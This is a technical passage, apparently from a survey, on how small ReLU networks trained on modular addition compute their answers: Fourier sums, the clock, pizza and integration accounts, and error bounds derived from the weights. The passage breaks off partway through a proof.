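The number of pieces needed for a given error grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Suppose N pieces cover a cube with d inputs in a regular grid. Each side then has N^(1/d) pieces, so the spacing is h = N^(−1/d), and the error, which is proportional to h², falls as N^(−2/d). Ignoring constants, an error of 1% requires N = 10ᵈ pieces, or 100 for two inputs and a million for six. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimension, and it also makes testing on a grid of inputs impractical. Depth does not remove it, since Nagler's optimal rate also has the number of inputs in its exponent. At that rate, doubling the width of a network with 20 inputs lowers the error by only about 13%.

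Checking also takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. *On polytopes* gives the example of a single layer with one neuron for each of d inputs, which cuts the input space into 2ᵈ regions. For 100 inputs this is more than 10³⁰ regions, too many to check one at a time, even though a formula for the layer fits on one line.

The usual reply is that functions worth learning have more structure than the worst case. Michaud and colleagues point out that a formula such as x₁·x₂·x₃ splits into two multiplications, each with two inputs. A network that learned the multiplications separately would solve two two-dimensional problems, so its error could fall as 1/N instead of N^(−2/3). On physics formulas with more than two inputs, their ReLU networks often improved at about this faster rate, at least while the networks were small, and they overtook simplex interpolation. Networks that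 the researchers forced to follow the formula's split scaled similarly and did slightly better.

This evidence is indirect, because two networks can improve at the same rate without computing in the same way. Michaud and colleagues inferred the split from the error curves and did not locate it in the weights. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) also reports a simple example that departs from the predicted rate. The number of inputs can still matter in practice. When Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to replace computationally demanding calculations in particle physics, the rate of improvement was related to the number of particles involved.

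A function may also avoid the curse of dimensionality by varying in only a few directions. Welper considers functions that depend only on a much smaller number of combinations of their d inputs. The smoothness that the theory requires then depends on that smaller number. Even if such structure probably exists, an analyst who wants a guarantee has to find the parts or directions in the weights and bound whatever the network computes outside them. Otherwise the only valid bound is the one for all d inputs.

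### The need for a known target

Even with one input, the bound δ + Mh²/8 cannot be computed from the weights alone, because δ depends on the target's true value at each knot and M limits the target's second derivative. Without a target, the knots still describe the function the network computes, but there is nothing to compare that function with. Kogan and colleagues propose a measure that divides the number of pieces a network uses by the fewest that would achieve a given accuracy, but they also define it only for a known target function.

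Training data cannot supply M, because samples alone do not limit how sharply the target bends between them, and they may also be noisy. One can assume a value for M, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being correct.

Scientific computing has many suitable targets, such as squares, cosines and solutions of well-understood equations. Most behaviours that people want guarantees about are not suitable. No formula states whether an answer is honest or a photograph shows a pedestrian, and a yes-or-no answer jumps at the boundary, so it has no bounded second derivative there. Generic verifiers can prove simpler properties without a full target, such as a limit on how much an output can change. The realistic candidates for the scheme-based argument are network components that carry out a definite mathematical operation.

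Modular addition is such an operation, but its inputs are discrete, so there are no points between them for a linear segment to interpolate. Networks trained on it use sinusoids instead.

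## Fourier sums in networks trained on modular addition

A network trained on modular addition usually represents each number as a position on several circles, then scores each possible answer with a sum of a few cosine waves. The waves all peak together only at the correct answer. This sum gives the four-premise argument an explicit target whose margin is easy to calculate. Researchers largely agree about the waves but disagree about how the networks produce them, and the rival accounts lead to different error bounds.

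### Placing numbers on circles

For a frequency k, the number a sits on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, and the embedding stores this position as the cosine and sine of the angle. With p = 59 and k = 12, consecutive numbers are about 73° apart. Five steps go once around the circle and end 6° past the starting point, so 0 and 5 are neighbours. On the circle for k = 18, neighbouring numbers differ by 23 modulo 59.

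Adding a and b means adding their angles, as on a clock face. The wave cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) measures how well a candidate answer c matches the total angle. It equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise. The network adds up such waves over its key frequencies:

logit of c ≈ Σ αₖ·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where αₖ is the strength of the wave with frequency k.

The main network of Nanda and colleagues, with p = 113, uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With the five strengths fitted, the formula explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values even lowered the test loss (the average penalty for errors) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results are not enough for a guarantee, because with 5% of the variance unexplained, the typical residual is about 22% of the typical spread of the logits, and the largest residual could be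 much bigger.

### A truncated Fourier series

Any function of a whole number modulo 59 is a constant plus waves with frequencies from 1 to 29. The ideal output for modular addition is a spike, which equals 1 when the offset d = a + b − c is zero and 0 otherwise. Its Fourier series contains every frequency at the same strength:

spike(d) = (1/59)·[1 + 2cos(2πd/59) + 2cos(2π·2d/59) + … + 2cos(2π·29d/59)]

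At d = 0 every cosine is 1, so the bracket equals 59. At any other offset the 29 cosines add up to −1/2, so the bracket is zero. The network's formula truncates this series, keeping a few of the 29 cosines and dropping the constant, which would raise every logit equally. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for the cosine weights of a network that uses all the frequencies and whose output approaches the full spike as it gets wider.

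Numerical analysts usually truncate a Fourier series by keeping the lowest frequencies, because the high ones contribute little to a smooth function. A spike contains all frequencies equally, so any four waves capture the same share of it, about 14% measured by squared error, which is a poor approximation. But the network only has to give the correct answer the highest logit, and the choice of frequencies matters a great deal for that.

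The table shows this for p = 59 with every wave at strength 1. The frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 come from the main network studied by Yip and colleagues. The scores and margins come from direct calculation, not from a published paper.

| Frequencies | Score of correct answer | Best wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 12, 18 | 2 | 1.927 | 0.073 |
| 12, 18, 21 | 3 | 2.448 | 0.552 |
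| 12, 18, 21, 22 | 4 | 1.889 | 2.111 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3.832 | 0.168 |
| All 29 | 29 | −0.5 | 29.5 |

With the network's four frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 19 in either direction. Its waves contribute about 0.659, 0.289, 0.080 and 0.862, for a total of 1.889. The next best is off by 3 and scores 1.737. The correct answer scores 2.11 more than the best wrong one, so the network must answer correctly if each of its logits is within 1.05 of its target score. Frequencies 1 to 4 give a much smaller margin because neighbouring answers stay close together on all four circles.

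Real networks give waves different strengths. In the MLP layer of Nanda and colleagues' network, the strongest wave was about 1.6 times as large as the weakest. An analyst would therefore put the measured strengths into the formula. Because the margin depends only on the offset, four frequencies and 29 offsets need just 116 cosines, whereas an exhaustive check requires running the network on 3,481 inputs.

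### How many frequencies a network needs

The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. If the frequencies are random, a wrong answer on any one circle has about a one-in-three chance of landing within 60° of the correct one, where its wave is above 0.5. The chance that it does so on all m circles is about 1/3ᵐ. A wrong answer outside that range on at least one circle scores at least 0.5 less than the correct answer. For p = 59 there are 29 different offsets, ignoring direction, so with four circles the expected number of offsets within 60° on every circle is 29/81, or about 0.36. Each additional frequency divides this expected number by three, so tripling p requires only one more.

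McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a precise version. For m random frequencies of equal strength, the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ if

m > [2·ln p − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Setting δ and ρ to one half gives 10 frequencies for p = 59, and 27 for a modulus a thousand times larger. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the four frequencies above already have a margin greater than half their number.

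Experiments on many architectures are consistent with this account. Most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained have three to five key frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, and found that a logarithmic curve closely fits the number of frequencies.

Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, since they learn all the available frequencies. He et al. found all 11 frequencies in a 512-neuron network with p = 23. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number learned, and McCracken et al. say they don't know why.

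The frequencies a neuron ends up with depend largely on chance. He et al. show that, when the starting weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow in parallel. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be the one that starts out largest and has the best-aligned input and output phases. Retraining from different starting weights can therefore change the key frequencies and, as a result, the margin.

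### The clock account

Nanda and colleagues explained the waves with trigonometric identities. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of the angles for a and b. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these together, using

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y

and the matching identity for the sine. This gives the position of a + b on each circle. The last matrices apply the same kind of identity again to compare that position with each answer c. Zhong and colleagues later named this method the clock.

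The evidence comes from examining the network's weights and neurons and from removing parts of its computation. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, account for almost all of the matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits, with a remainder below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Of the 512 neurons, 433 have more than 85% of their variation explained by products of waves at a single frequency. Removing any key frequency from the logits sharply raised the loss, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP output made the network perform worse than random guessing.

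These tests strongly support the Fourier sum but provide less evidence about the multiplication. Yip and colleagues object that this account treats the MLP layer as a black box, because it describes the waves that enter and leave the layer without explaining how ReLU neurons turn one into the other. Summaries still usually describe the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition, as the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* does.

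### The pizza account

Zhong and colleagues found that networks with constant attention behave differently. Constant attention can only average the two embeddings, and the average of two points on a circle lies inside it, like a topping on a pizza. For frequency k, the midpoint is

cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

so the line from the centre through this point depends only on a + b. The cosine in front can be negative, which puts the point on the opposite side of the centre. The MLP layer removes this ambiguity by doubling the angle, since opposite directions coincide after doubling.

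Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplication. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily produce absolute values. This two-term version is off by up to 0.17, but trained networks combine many neurons with different phases and do better. The resulting logits are

Σ αₖ·|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor weakens each wave for some pairs of inputs, and it vanishes when a and b sit opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. For p = 59 and k = 12, the wave shrinks to under 3% of its full height when the inputs differ by 27.

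A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others. In the same example, the waves for frequencies 18, 21 and 22 keep 73%, 34% and 98% of their height. Zhong and colleagues found that a constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. A network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three. Trained pizza networks also have weaker waves at twice each key frequency, which help with the nearly opposite pairs.

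When the network is restricted to a single circle, the pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a small change to the embedding of a affects the logits in the same way as a small change to that of b, as it should under the pizza method. The constant-attention network scored 99% on this measure of symmetry, and the ordinary one scored 33%. They then varied the strength of attention between these extremes and saw a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, which came at a higher attention strength in wider networks.

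Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings close enough to circles to pass the test, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others had embeddings arranged along lines or more complicated curves. An analyst therefore has to establish the Fourier structure in each network rather than assume it from the task.

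### The dispute over what networks learn

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers, and only 8 is in both cosets.

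A prime modulus has no factors to give such remainders, but numbers that lie close together on a circle still form a group, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. For p = 59 and k = 12, the answers closest to the correct answer c on the circle are c ± 5, then c ± 10, and so on. For k = 18 they are c ± 23, then c ± 13, since 46 is the same as −13 modulo 59. Each frequency gives higher scores to its own group, and only c scores near the top at every frequency.

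The experiments covered networks with one to four layers. In multilayer perceptrons, replacing each first-layer neuron's input with one fitted wave in a and another in b, the two numbers being added, usually didn't reduce accuracy. With the composite modulus 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, which produce exact cosets. In deeper transformers, however, some neurons in later layers also contained waves in a + b, so the same simple description didn't fit every layer.

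In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the ReLU neurons in hundreds of trained networks, including a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in each group of neurons that shared a frequency, and the points formed the same pizza-like disc. Only networks that received a and b as separate inputs formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

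This is good evidence that the two types of network process the inputs similarly up to the ReLU, but their logits, which determine the margin, can still differ. Zhong and colleagues had scored networks from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the correct logit depends less on a − b. Their clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network scored 0.17.

Researchers also disagree about the exact shape of the waves. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, from 15 random starting points. Most neurons had input weights close to a square wave, which switches between one positive and one negative value. The output phase matched the sum of the two input phases almost perfectly, as it does for cosine weights. Deleting the neurons without a clear frequency changed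 accuracy by 0.0004 on average.

Swaroop then replaced the learned weights with ideal waves that kept only each neuron's frequency and phases. In networks trained with 30% of their labels deliberately wrong, accuracy on unseen sums rose from 0.40% to 95.8% with square input waves and cosine output waves. These networks had evidently learned most of the right structure despite failing on unseen sums. For networks trained on correct labels, ideal cosines gave 99.96% and square inputs 99.92%, a difference too small to show which shape was right, so the evidence for square waves comes from the weights themselves.

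Swaroop suggests that ReLU favours square waves. He bases this on hand-built networks, in which square waves gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU but lower accuracy with a squaring activation. With 64 ReLU neurons, square waves reached 44% and cosines 37%. But ReLU cannot be the whole explanation, since He and colleagues also used it and found weights that cosine curves fit almost perfectly. They used a smaller modulus, trained on all the pairs and gave a and b the same input weights, but neither study isolates which of these differences matters.

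He and colleagues also show that correct answers are weak evidence of the exact function a network computes. They trained a network with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other activation functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x² and x⁴, but dropped to about 4%, roughly the level of guessing, with x and x³. They argue that this happens because the network depends on the part of the activation that has the same value at x and −x.

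*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single neuron trained on the task need not end up with a single frequency, and that this holds under several kinds of training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find Fourier waves just because they can represent addition, and derives their emergence from the statistics of the training data.

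### Rival readings and their error bounds

The accounts would lead to different bounds, most clearly on the margin, even where they predict the same answers. For frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 at equal strength, the clock formula has a margin of 2.11 for every pair of inputs. Direct calculation with the pizza formula gives a smallest margin of 0.34, when the inputs differ by 4 and the wrong answer is off by 20. If every wave may be off by the same fraction of its height, the clock formula can tolerate errors of about 26% and the pizza formula about 9%.

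Neither formula alone describes the pizza networks exactly. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fits the complete logits of their constant-attention network better, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The pizza formula better fits the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of ReLU, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85. The weaker waves at twice the key frequencies account for the difference. Ignoring these waves in a proof would mean counting them as residual and using too small a margin for some inputs.

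Using every frequency doesn't remove the problem. He and colleagues analysed a network with the activation x², for which the extra factor is cos²(πk(a − b)/p). The product of waves then splits into three:

½·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + ¼·cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) + ¼·cos(2πk(2b − c)/p)

Summing over all the frequencies gives a full spike at a + b and false spikes of half the height at 2a and 2b. For inputs 3 and 8 modulo 23, the correct answer is 11 and the false spikes are at 6 and 16. The margin is p/8, or 2.875, compared with 11.5 for the clock formula with the same frequencies.

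This reading makes the error from a finite number of neurons unusually easy to compute. With x² as the activation function and equal neuron strengths, the unwanted terms at each frequency cancel if the cosines and sines of twice the phases sum to zero and those of four times the phases do too. If they don't cancel completely, an analyst could use these sums to bound the remaining error. ReLU produces further terms that these sums don't cover, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the trained network.

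If the input weights were square waves, bounding the error would require a different theorem. With weights of +1 or −1, the two inputs to a neuron add up to 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU outputs 2 when both are positive and 0 otherwise. A slight phase shift can make this output jump from 0 to 2, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A bound based on total variation, the sum of a function's rises and falls, could replace the Lipschitz bound. Treating the weights as cosines would avoid the jumps but leave a large residual, because a single cosine captures only 81% of the variance of a perfect square wave.

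Swaroop's networks also spread 256 neurons over 48 frequencies. That leaves about five neurons per frequency, too few for an accurate integral, and a and b have separate phases. Swaroop proves that networks built from such waves with random phases become perfectly accurate as the width goes to infinity. In the proof, the errors of different neurons average out at the slow Monte Carlo rate, so the result supports a prediction about typical wide networks but not a worst-case guarantee for one set of trained weights.

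The approximate Chinese remainder account is too general to give an error bound by itself. It covers both clock and pizza networks because it does not specify how neurons produce their waves, but the truncation error arises in that step. The account still helps with premise 4, because the theorem of McCracken and colleagues predicts the size of the margin.

Researchers can also judge competing interpretations by the bounds they yield on a model's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that a tighter proved bound can indicate a more faithful interpretation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this idea to group operations, a generalisation of modular addition for which two earlier explanations conflicted. Its combined explanation gave good accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the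 networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation.

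## Numerical integration inside a modular addition network

In December 2024, Yip and colleagues proposed an explanation of how the ReLU neurons turn input waves into output waves, a step that earlier accounts had left unexplained. In their account, each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate an integral whose exact value is the wave the network needs. Their work is the most direct evidence that a trained network can learn a textbook numerical method without anyone building it in.

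### The network and the missing step

Their constant-attention transformers have four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Each network was trained on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs for p = 59 and answered every pair correctly after 10,000 passes through the training set. They trained networks from 151 random starting points and analysed one, with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, in the most detail.

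In most of the networks, the path that bypasses the neurons accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the logits, so the task is to explain the sum over the neurons. For frequency k, the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle is ω = 2πk/p. In the pizza account, the layer doubles the angle ω(a + b)/2. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by running every input pair through the layer, but that doesn't show how the neurons double the angle.

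*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a workshop poster (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), includes an accurate description of a network that doesn't explain its mechanism. For a network with 128 neurons, it lists 44 ReLU terms with three coefficients each, followed by 44 more weights for a single output direction. A reader couldn't tell from this list that the layer doubles an angle.

### Patterns in the neurons' phases

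Yip and colleagues rewrote the weights as waves, each with a size and a phase. They found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency, which is almost always the same for its input and output weights. For most neurons in the main network, this frequency explains more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The neurons therefore divide into four groups, one for each key frequency.

Within a group, the output phase is twice the input phase, so a neuron whose input wave has a phase of 40° has an output wave with a phase of about 80°. For frequency 12, a straight line fits this relation with an R² above 0.99. The relation holds only at a neuron's main frequency.

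The phases also spread around the whole circle. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians (about 3°), which implies roughly 116 neurons in the group, and a standard deviation of 0.049. The phases are roughly uniform in their overall distribution, as Yip and colleagues conclude, but their spacing is irregular. Points placed at random on a circle also have gaps with a standard deviation close to the mean.

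These patterns make the description much shorter. A neuron has 59 input values, one for each number, and 59 output weights. If the patterns held exactly, three numbers (a frequency, a phase and a size) would replace all 118.

### The integral identity

Take a neuron with frequency k and phase φᵢ, and write s for ω(a + b)/2 and t for ωc. Its input is the average of two waves, which a standard identity turns into a product:

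½cos(ωa + φᵢ) + ½cos(ωb + φᵢ) = cos(ω(a − b)/2)·cos(s + φᵢ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so its size can move outside the sum. Suppose for now that it is positive. What remains of the neuron's contribution to answer c is

wᵢ·ReLU[cos(s + φᵢ)]·cos(t + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ combines the sizes of its input and output waves. Now imagine a layer with one neuron for every possible phase. The sum becomes an integral over the full circle, and it has a simple exact value:

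∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)]·cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(2s − t)

The proof takes four steps:

1. Replace φ with θ = s + φ. Because the integral covers a full circle, its starting point doesn't matter. The second wave becomes cos(2θ − (2s − t)).
2. Split this wave into cos(2s − t)·cos 2θ + sin(2s − t)·sin 2θ.
3. The sine part integrates to zero, because ReLU[cos θ] has the same value at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign.
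4. The cosine part leaves the area under ReLU[cos θ]·cos 2θ. This function is zero except between −π/2 and π/2, where it equals ½cos θ + ½cos 3θ. The two terms have areas 1 and −1/3, which add up to 2/3.

Since 2s − t equals ω(a + b − c), the result is a wave that peaks at the correct answer. This requires the output phase to be twice the input phase. If the two phases were equal, the same steps would give a wave that peaks where c is half of a + b.

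Doubling also handles the case where cos(ω(a − b)/2) is negative. The neurons then receive −cos(s + φ), the same wave shifted by half a turn. Shifting φ by half a turn shifts 2φ by a full turn, so the integral doesn't change. The group's total therefore depends only on the absolute value of the factor and is proportional to the pizza formula, |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|·cos(ω(a + b − c)).

One can also split ReLU(x) into a linear half, x/2, and an absolute-value half, |x|/2. The linear half integrates to zero here, and the absolute-value half contributes the entire 2/3. (An appendix to the paper swaps these two results.) This would explain why the network of He and colleagues stayed accurate when the absolute value replaced ReLU, but not when a linear function did.

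### Neurons as rectangles

A real group has about a hundred neurons instead of infinitely many, so its sum is a quadrature rule for the integral. The sum can be drawn as a row of rectangles, one per neuron, sorted by phase. Each rectangle's height is ReLU[cos(s + φ)]·cos(t + 2φ) at the neuron's phase, and its width is wᵢ, scaled so that the widths add up to 2π. The heights change with a, b and c, but the phases and widths, which are the rule's nodes and node weights, stay the same for every input.

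If such a rule uses evenly spaced phases, and a + b and c are both zero, the exact integral is 0.667. With 8 equal rectangles, one of them at the top of the wave, the rule gives 0.785. It gives 0.693 with 16 and 0.673 with 32, so each doubling divides the error by about four.

By this standard the trained network is not very efficient. For the absolute-value half, 116 evenly spaced, equally weighted phases would bring the error below 0.1% of the integral's average size, whereas Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3% to 5%. But the network does much better than chance, since the typical error with 116 random, equally weighted phases would be about a third of the integral's average size.

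The sum can still be fairly accurate with irregular gaps because the integrand consists mostly of a few slow waves around the circle. The errors largely cancel if each of those waves averages to nearly zero over the neurons, weighted by their sizes. He and colleagues observed this kind of balance in their networks. Within a frequency group, the averages of the cosine and sine of the phase, and of two, three and four times the phase, were all close to zero.

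Yip and colleagues call their general method the "infinite-width lens" because it treats a layer as a finite approximation of an infinitely wide one. The method requires that the neurons lie along a line or curve, that their weights match their spacing, and that neighbouring neurons respond similarly. In this network, the neurons lie on a circle, positioned by phase. A rectangle's height changes at most twice as fast as the phase, so it changes by at most 0.11 across an average gap of 0.054.

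If the conditions hold, an analyst can work out the integral with algebra instead of running the layer on each input. The algebra was easy here because the inputs split into the sum a + b, which determines the correct answer, and the difference a − b, which affects only the strength of the wave. Changing a + b shifts the input wave around the circle, and the substitution θ = s + φ undoes the shift. Yip and colleagues think some of these steps could apply to other MLP layers, including layers whose integrals have no exact formula.

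In the workshop abstract, Yip, Agrawal and Gross present their finding as a correction to the common picture of neurons as switches that turn on when a feature is present. In this network, the useful quantity is the total output of a group of neurons, which varies continuously, and a single neuron's output means little on its own.

### Doubled frequencies and the weak pairs

The integral leads to the pizza formula, but the clock formula fits the complete logits better because each neuron's input also contains a second, weaker wave. Yip and colleagues work out how this wave strengthens the correct answer when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle.

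This wave almost always has twice the neuron's main frequency. For neurons with main frequency 12 it has frequency 24. For those with main frequency 22 it has frequency 15, because frequencies 44 and 15 give the same cosine values modulo 59. Its phase is twice the main input phase plus π, or half a turn. Averaging it over a and b gives

−cos(ω(a − b))·cos(2s + 2φᵢ)

If this wave passed through the ReLU alone, the same substitution as before would turn its sum over neurons into

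−(π/2)·cos(ω(a − b))·cos(ω(a + b − c))

multiplied by the size of the wave. When a and b are nearly opposite, ω(a − b) is close to π and its cosine is close to −1. The minus signs cancel, so the term raises the correct answer exactly where the main wave fails. When a and b are close together, the term lowers the correct answer, but there the main wave is at its strongest.

In the trained network, both waves pass through the same ReLU, which is not equivalent to applying a ReLU to each wave and adding the results. Yip and colleagues therefore also derive the integral with both waves inside the ReLU. The result is still a multiple of cos(ω(a + b − c)), and the multiplier depends only on a − b. The correct answer keeps the highest score as long as this multiplier is positive.

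The table shows the multiplier when the doubled wave is 15% as large as the main one, a size chosen for illustration. The values come from evaluating the integral directly, without the constant that the neurons' inputs may also contain.

| \|cos(ω(a − b)/2)\| | Main wave only | With the doubled wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a and b opposite) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
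| 1 (a and b equal) | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The doubled wave keeps the strength from falling to zero for opposite inputs, and the strongest and weakest cases then differ only by a factor of about two. A wave of this size would account for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's input, which is consistent with the dominance of the main frequency. For a single key frequency, the multipliers would give an R² of about 0.97 for the clock formula and 0.89 for the pizza formula, close to the 0.98 and 0.86 measured for the whole network. A small correction at the neurons' inputs can thus explain why the logits of a pizza network look like those of a clock.

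The correction comes mainly through the linear half of ReLU. That half contributes nothing to the integral of the main wave, but it passes on the doubled wave, which already has the frequency of the output weights. This is why the pizza formula fits the absolute-value half alone so well.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed the doubled frequencies but thought them unimportant in the finished network. They conjectured that these waves form early in training to help with the weak pairs, and that training later prunes them. In their example, the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the three doubled ones alone gave only 16.7%. This evidence is compatible with the later explanation, because accuracy depends only on whether the correct logit is the highest, not on its margin over the others. The doubled waves can matter little for accuracy and still widen the smallest margins,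 on which a guarantee depends.

Not every modular addition network has this repair. He et al. started each neuron with a single frequency k, and small extra waves appeared during training. In the input weights, these waves had three and five times the original frequency, not twice. Their network also had no trainable embedding, and it isn't clear which difference in the set-up matters.

### Replication across random starts

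The detailed results above come from one network. Yip and colleagues checked the main patterns in all 151:

- In 100 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant. Another 27 had fewer than 10 mismatched neurons out of 512.
- Of those 100 networks, 78 showed the doubled phase at every key frequency, with an R² above 0.9.
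- Of the same 100, 54 had phases that counted as roughly uniform, meaning that the average gap was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps.

They conclude that the phenomenon appears in most trained networks. The first two checks support this only narrowly, since 78 networks are 52% of the total. The third check isn't very informative, because random phases would also pass it about half the time. Comparing the sums with the integrals is a more relevant test. The 100 networks had 358 pairs of a network and a key frequency, and in 295 of these pairs (82%), all the measured integration errors were below 10%. Nobody has shown what the remaining networks do instead.

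In about 84% of neurons, the second-largest wave was at twice the main frequency. For most combinations of network and key frequency, the phase of this second wave followed the predicted relation.

### Why training produces these phases

He et al. later found the same doubled phases and the same even coverage of the circle in a different architecture, with p = 23. They explain how the doubling arises using D, the difference between twice a neuron's input phase and its output phase. Early in training, the neuron's waves grow at a rate proportional to cos D, so they grow faster as D approaches zero. D moves towards zero at a rate proportional to sin D, and this rate also increases as the waves get larger.

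They prove that if the input and output phases start random and independent, then in the limit of infinitely many neurons the input phases end up uniformly distributed and each output phase is exactly twice its input phase. The proof uses the activation x², very small starting weights and simplified training dynamics. The result suggests that the phases cover the circle because they started at random, which fits the irregular gaps that Yip and colleagues measured. However, random phases with equal weights would leave an error much larger than 3% to 5%, so training must also adjust the neurons' sizes or phases to balance the sum.

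He et al. built networks by hand with 128 neurons and all the available frequencies, and varied how much of the circle the neurons' phases covered. With phases covering only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving all 23 answers equal probability. With two fifths it fell to 0.002, and with the full circle to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is what one would expect if the neurons act as nodes in a numerical integral over the whole circle, since leaving out most of the range gives the wrong value however many nodes cover the rest.

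### Two phases instead of one

In networks that receive a and b through separate weights, such as Swaroop's, each neuron has two input phases, and its output phase is their sum. The doubled phase is the special case where the two input phases are equal. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same rule, again with uniformly distributed phases, for a generalised form of modular addition.

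The corresponding integral runs over both phases. If the weights are cosines, its average value per neuron is 0.135·cos(ω(a + b − c)), with no factor that depends on a − b, so such a network would have no weak pairs to repair. But the neurons would have to cover a two-dimensional surface instead of a circle, and covering it as densely takes many more neurons. An analyst would also need a two-dimensional version of the infinite-width lens.

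*Probability-Signature Dynamics* and Swaroop both prove that random phases of this kind are enough in a sufficiently wide ReLU network. In Swaroop's hand-built networks with cosine weights, random phases and p = 97, accuracy was 13% with 32 neurons, 75% with 128, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512. Each neuron's contribution to the correct logit is mostly noise, with a standard deviation more than three times its average, so it takes many neurons for the errors to cancel.

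Networks with ordinary, trainable attention may be closer to the original case, since their ReLU neurons receive the same pizza-like disc of inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that these neurons also respond most strongly when a and b are close together. The integral over a single phase could therefore apply to them, but only if their output weights also have doubled phases and suitable sizes. Yip and colleagues tested those properties only in networks with constant attention.

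## Error bounds for the learned integration rule

If a frequency group had infinitely many neurons, its total output would be exactly the wave the network needs. A real group has about a hundred, so its output has some error. Yip and colleagues used the trained weights to calculate a bound on this error that holds for every input. The bound takes very little computation, but it is more than ten times the error they measured. Classical results on integrating periodic functions explain much of this gap and suggest a tighter bound.

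### A bound from the rectangles

The published bound covers the absolute-value half of ReLU, which produces the whole integral of the main wave. Without its factor of one half, the curve above the rectangles is

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)|·cos(t + 2φ)

where s is ω(a + b)/2 and t is ωc, as before. Its exact integral over the circle is (4/3)·cos(2s − t), so the target wave has a peak of 4/3. The curve is never steeper than 2, which makes 2 its Lipschitz constant. The bound then takes four steps:

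1. Sort the group's neurons by phase and lay their rectangles end to end around the circle. Rectangle i has width wᵢ, and its height is the height of the curve at φᵢ.
2. At a distance d from φᵢ, the curve's height differs from the rectangle's by at most 2d.
3. Add up these differences across the rectangle. If φᵢ lies inside it, at distances d₁ and d₂ from the two edges, the area is wrong by at most d₁² + d₂². If φᵢ lies outside, with d₂ the distance to the farther edge, the area is wrong by at most d₂² − d₁². (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.)
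4. Add the results for all the rectangles.

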